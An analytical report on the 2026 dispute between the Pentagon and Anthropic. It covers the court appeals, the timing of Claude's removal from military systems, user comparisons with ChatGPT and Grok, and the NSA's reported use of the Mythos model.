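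Morse (2026) thought the full D.C. Circuit was likely to rehear the case, though full courts rarely do so. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had sided with the executive branch. That is a small sample, and Morse chose the cases because the court had stepped in. The divided vote and the conflict with the California judgment probably help Anthropic more than these precedents do. The petition was still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November.

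In California, the government was expected to appeal Lin's final judgment, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported in August. The government normally has 60 days to do so. The possible outcomes would have rather different effects:

| Outcome | Effect on the Pentagon | Effect on contractors |
|---|---|---|
| The D.C. Circuit leaves its September ruling in place | The exclusion continues until the Pentagon withdraws it | They still cannot use Claude on defense contracts |
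| The full court finds only that notice came too late | The Pentagon may have to hear Anthropic and decide again | Perhaps none at first |
| The full court finds that Anthropic is not a supply chain risk under the 2018 law | It can still decline to buy Claude, using its ordinary powers | The designation no longer bars Claude, but the terms of a contract still might |
| The government appeals Lin's judgment and wins | The § 3252 designation and the government-wide ban could return | They could face two designations instead of one |

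A ruling that notice came too late might not end Claude's exclusion. In the Hesai case and two earlier ones, the D.C. Circuit found procedural faults and sent the decisions back to the government without canceling them. If it did the same here, Claude could stay excluded while the Pentagon followed the proper steps and quite possibly reached the same result.

Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not oblige the Pentagon to use Claude, because cancelling a designation only removes a legal bar. The Pentagon could still choose another company's model because it is faster or cheaper, or because its maker accepts terms that Anthropic rejects. To get a contract, Anthropic would still have to accept the "any lawful use" term or persuade the Pentagon to make an exception. The Pentagon could not lawfully reject Anthropic to punish it for its speech, but that motive would be hard to prove because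 the two sides have a real disagreement over terms on record.

Contractors would gain more, because a company that had prepared for a return to Claude could restore the model in a military product if its contract allowed it. The Pentagon's April removal memorandum might still prevent this, because it may not depend on the designation. Officials would have to withdraw the memorandum, or Anthropic might need to challenge it separately.

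## Was Claude removed on time, and how do the replacements compare?

The Pentagon removed Claude about a month after its original deadline of 27 August. It either met its last deadline, 29 September, or missed it by up to six days. Accounts of the final weeks conflict, especially about whether people were still using Claude in Maven.

On 10 September Michael told reporters, "I'd say about 90% has transitioned," according to Vincent. He said all the Maven and other Palantir work had moved months earlier, and he expected to finish the rest by the end of the month. On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products. But the BBC's sources said Claude had still been in use the week before, including in Maven and for operations against Iran.

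### Which claims can both be true?

Most of these statements are compatible. If a tenth of the work still depended on Claude on 10 September, some use could easily have continued until the end of the month. The Pentagon could also have stopped using Claude by 5 October even if people were using it a few days earlier. Because 5 October was a Monday, "the week before" began on 28 September and included both the official deadline of 29 September and Michael's own target of 30 September. Someone who last used Claude on 28 September would have been on time.

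The two claims about Maven cannot both be literally true. If all of Maven's work had been moved off Claude months before September, nobody could have been using Claude in Maven at the end of that month.

Several explanations are possible. Maven lets military units build their own functions, and Palantir's Shyam Sankar has said the people who build AI applications for the Pentagon choose their own models. Michael may have meant that Palantir's standard features had moved off Claude, while some units' own functions still used it. Palantir may also have kept Claude available as a fallback. The BBC's sources could have used "Maven" loosely, as many news reports did in early 2026, or Michael could have overstated the progress.

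Michael spoke on the record, and his job gave him a view of the whole department. But he had also led the dispute with Anthropic, so he had a reason to present the switch as nearly finished. The BBC's sources were anonymous, but they only needed to know of one part of Maven that still used Claude, while Michael had to know that none did. The most likely explanation is that Maven had mostly moved by the summer and that some uses of Claude remained. Daily counts of the requests each system sent to Claude would settle the question, but the Pentagon has not published any.

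Sankar also said in October that the Pentagon had replaced Anthropic's AI. His company benefits from a successful switch, but it is well placed to know which models Maven uses.

### How late was the removal?

The exact date the last user lost access is not public. It was no earlier than 28 September if the BBC's sources were right, and no later than 5 October if the Pentagon's statement was right. The table compares both dates with each deadline.

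| Deadline | If use ended on 28 September | If use ended on 5 October |
|---|---|---|
| 27 August (the February orders) | 32 days late | 39 days late |
| 1 or 2 September (the first removal memorandum) | 27 or 26 days late | 34 or 33 days late |
| 29 September (the second removal memorandum) | 1 day early | 6 days late |

The Pentagon missed the earlier deadlines even if the BBC's sources were wrong, because Michael said on 10 September that about a tenth of the work had not yet moved.

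Some news reports were less precise about the delay. iNews24's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026), a South Korean report on the BBC's story, put it at about two months, although its own dates, the end of August and 5 October, are only five weeks apart. It attributed the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude. Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026), a Spanish report from 20 October, put the delay at more than a month from Hegseth's deadline and said that nobody had explained it.

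The second removal memorandum partly explains the delay. From April, the Pentagon's organizations officially had until 29 September, so an office that stopped using Claude in mid-September was following its instructions. The number of systems could plausibly explain the need for extra time, but no official seems to have given that reason publicly.

### What might "90%" count?

Michael was talking about the military's classified systems, but he did not say whether he was counting systems, users, workloads or contracts. These measures can give very different results.

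Suppose ten classified systems used Claude, one with 40,000 users and the other nine with 1,000 each. If the Pentagon replaced Claude in just the nine small systems, the change would cover 90% of the systems but only 18% of the users.

Counting workloads could lead to a third answer. A workload might mean a type of task, such as summarizing intercepted messages, or the amount of computing a task needs. A few automated programs can send a model more requests than thousands of people do, so moving most users may not move most requests.

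The number of contracts is the least informative measure of Claude's removal. One contract with Palantir can cover many systems, and a company can sign an amendment while the old model is still running. Counting contracts would help check that suppliers had done their paperwork, but it would not show how many people still relied on Claude.

These percentages also depend on the list of things to replace, and the Pentagon began the phase-out with little information about who used Claude. If an office failed to report a small tool, that tool would be missing from both the total and the unfinished count, so the percentage would be too high. "Transitioned" is also ambiguous. It could mean that users had a new model or that they had lost access to Claude, and while both ran in parallel, only the first would be true.

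If Michael was counting users, 90% would be unsurprising once Maven had moved, because Maven probably had a large share of them. The remaining 10% could then have been many small systems. If he was counting systems, the remainder could have been a few difficult ones. Nobody outside the Pentagon can check the figure or tell how much work was left without knowing what he counted, which systems were on the list and what "transitioned" meant.

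### Do users prefer the new models?

Michael said that Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both. He also said that the change had "been great" and that each model had different strengths "depending on the mission".

This is the most direct public comparison of the models in military use, but it is one official's summary of other people's opinions. Michael did not say how many users he meant or which versions they had compared. After February the Pentagon had little reason to approve new versions of Claude, so Maven's users were probably comparing a recent ChatGPT with a Claude model at least several months old. The comparison is still useful to a commander, who has to choose among the models available, but it is weaker evidence that OpenAI makes better models than Anthropic.

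Grok's speed is also hard to interpret. A model can be fast because it is small or efficient, or because it has plenty of processors and few users. Grok might slow down if thousands more people started using it. Speed is also not evidence of accuracy, and a faster Grok could still have the inconsistency that a contractor complained about in March.

Earlier reports were more favorable to Claude. According to ARY News, Pentagon staff, former officials and IT contractors told Reuters in May that they were reluctant to give up Anthropic's tools, which they considered better than the alternatives. Bloomberg reported the same month that Claude had won fans in the department for its performance and ease of use.

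These opinions and Michael's in September may both have been right at the time, because OpenAI released newer models in between. The people who spoke to Reuters also had a reason to dislike the change, since they would have to do the work of switching. No measurements from the Pentagon's comparison with 25 experienced users are public.

iNews24 reports that the military's use of OpenAI's tools has grown recently. This is weak evidence of quality, because people who have lost Claude will use the alternatives more whether or not they like them.

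### ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil

Most of the other comments about the new models come from users of GenAI.mil. ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini there on 31 August, but they did not replace Claude, because the portal had never offered it. When the portal opened in December 2025, officials said Claude would be added along with ChatGPT and Grok, but the contract dispute ended that plan, according to DefenseScoop.

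The portal's audience is much larger than Maven's. The Pentagon designed it for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors, and over 1.3 million people used it in its first five months, ARY News reported. Those early users had only Gemini, so the number does not measure how popular ChatGPT or Grok is.

ChatGPT Mil, the portal's version of ChatGPT, is for unclassified work that involves many documents, such as planning, policy, logistics and administration. At launch, users could upload files, organize their work into projects and make custom GPTs, which are versions of the chatbot with saved instructions. A person familiar with OpenAI's work said employees could use it for repetitive tasks such as filling out travel forms. The Pentagon said it would add more features over time.

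The official mentioned earlier, who could do four hours of government work in 20 minutes at home with Claude, blamed the lack of agents and of links to email and other programs, which is a limit of the platform. If the Pentagon put Claude on the same portal with the same restrictions, the official would probably still have to copy text in and out by hand. A paid version of ChatGPT at home might also be much faster than ChatGPT Mil at work. The twelvefold difference is therefore weak evidence of which model is better.

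The complaint about agents is also a little puzzling, because in July the GenAI.mil task force was teaching Pacific Fleet sailors to build them. Some users may have had tools that others lacked, or the official may have wanted agents that could work across email and other programs. The official expected the system to improve but warned the department to "not oversell where we are in the AI journey".

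None of this shows how well the replacements work on classified networks. Maven already connects its models to databases and tools, so its users may not have the problems that people reported on GenAI.mil. They could have other problems, such as too few processors or older versions of the models, that people on unclassified networks wouldn't notice.

### Mythos and the National Security Agency

While the Pentagon was removing Claude, other parts of the government were trying to get Mythos, Anthropic's model with unusually strong cybersecurity skills. In April, Anthropic limited the first version, Mythos Preview, to about 40 organizations because it considered the model's ability to help with cyberattacks too dangerous for wider release. By 16 April the White House was discussing how federal agencies might use it, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos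 despite blacklist* (2026). The next day Amodei met Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary.

Sources expected the next steps to involve departments other than the Pentagon. But two people told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was already using Mythos Preview. One of them said it was also being used elsewhere in the department. Reuters could not immediately verify this, according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026).

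The Financial Times reported in June that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations and that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency to adapt the model and support its use. According to The Decoder's summary, *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, the model could help the agency break into networks in China or Iran. It was unclear whether the engineers took part in active operations.

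On paper, the NSA falls under the Pentagon's ban, because the March removal memorandum covered every component without an exemption. The Decoder writes that the NSA's supply of Mythos was exempt. *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) covers the same Financial Times story but describes Anthropic as theoretically banned from serving any branch of the department. No published order confirms an exemption.

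The best evidence for an exemption is a New York Times report that Wiles personally approved the arrangement. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, the intelligence agencies did not have enough of Nvidia's latest chips to run current models from OpenAI and other companies. Mythos could run on older chips, so it was supposedly the only short-term option for the NSA's classified networks. This would fit the memorandum's condition that exempt organizations have no viable alternative, although the memorandum gave the decision to the Pentagon's chief information officer, not the White House.

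The reported terms are surprising after the dispute in February. The contract, which the two sides were still finalizing, barred the model from processing Americans' data and did not include the "any lawful use" term. The White House reportedly wanted to use it as a template for agreements with other companies. The restriction may limit the NSA less than it would other agencies, because the NSA's main job is foreign intelligence. Even so, if the report is accurate, the government was ready to accept a limit from Anthropic on a Pentagon agency's use of the model that was much like one the Pentagon had refused.

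The engineers' work is also hard to reconcile with the supply chain risk designation. The government argued in court that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future model, yet the company's staff were reportedly adapting a model inside one of the most secretive US agencies. Officials could reasonably reply that Mythos was useful enough to justify the risk in one place, under close supervision. But if so, close supervision might have controlled the risk elsewhere too.

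Pentagon leaders did not soften their position. In May, Michael said of Anthropic, "They're not going to be a vendor to the Department of War," according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CTO says Anthropic won't be DOD vendor*. He treated Mythos as separate from the dispute and told Bloomberg that he expected rivals to release models with similar capabilities every month or two. Those models would not have helped the NSA immediately if it lacked the chips to run them. The White House had approved $9 billion for new AI chips, but Congress still had to agree.

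Civilian agencies wanted Mythos too, but in June they were still waiting for the White House to tell them how they could use it (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House*). The administration was still divided in September, when Michael reaffirmed the Pentagon's blacklist despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

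By then, parts of the NSA had lost access to the newer Mythos 5 for a reason unrelated to the Pentagon's ban. In June the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic, which made the company pull back its most advanced models. Some NSA analysts learned on 19 June that they would lose access, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). One source said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under existing arrangements. Its red teams, which try to break into the government's own networks to test their security, had reportedly lost Mythos altogether because their permission came from Anthropic's early-access program.

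If the NSA was still using any version of Mythos in October, the Pentagon as a whole had not stopped using Anthropic's products, even if it had removed Claude from every other classified system. The Pentagon's statement that month could still be accurate if officials meant only the products covered by the removal order and did not count the NSA, which was exempt. Whether the NSA still had Mythos at that point is not public.
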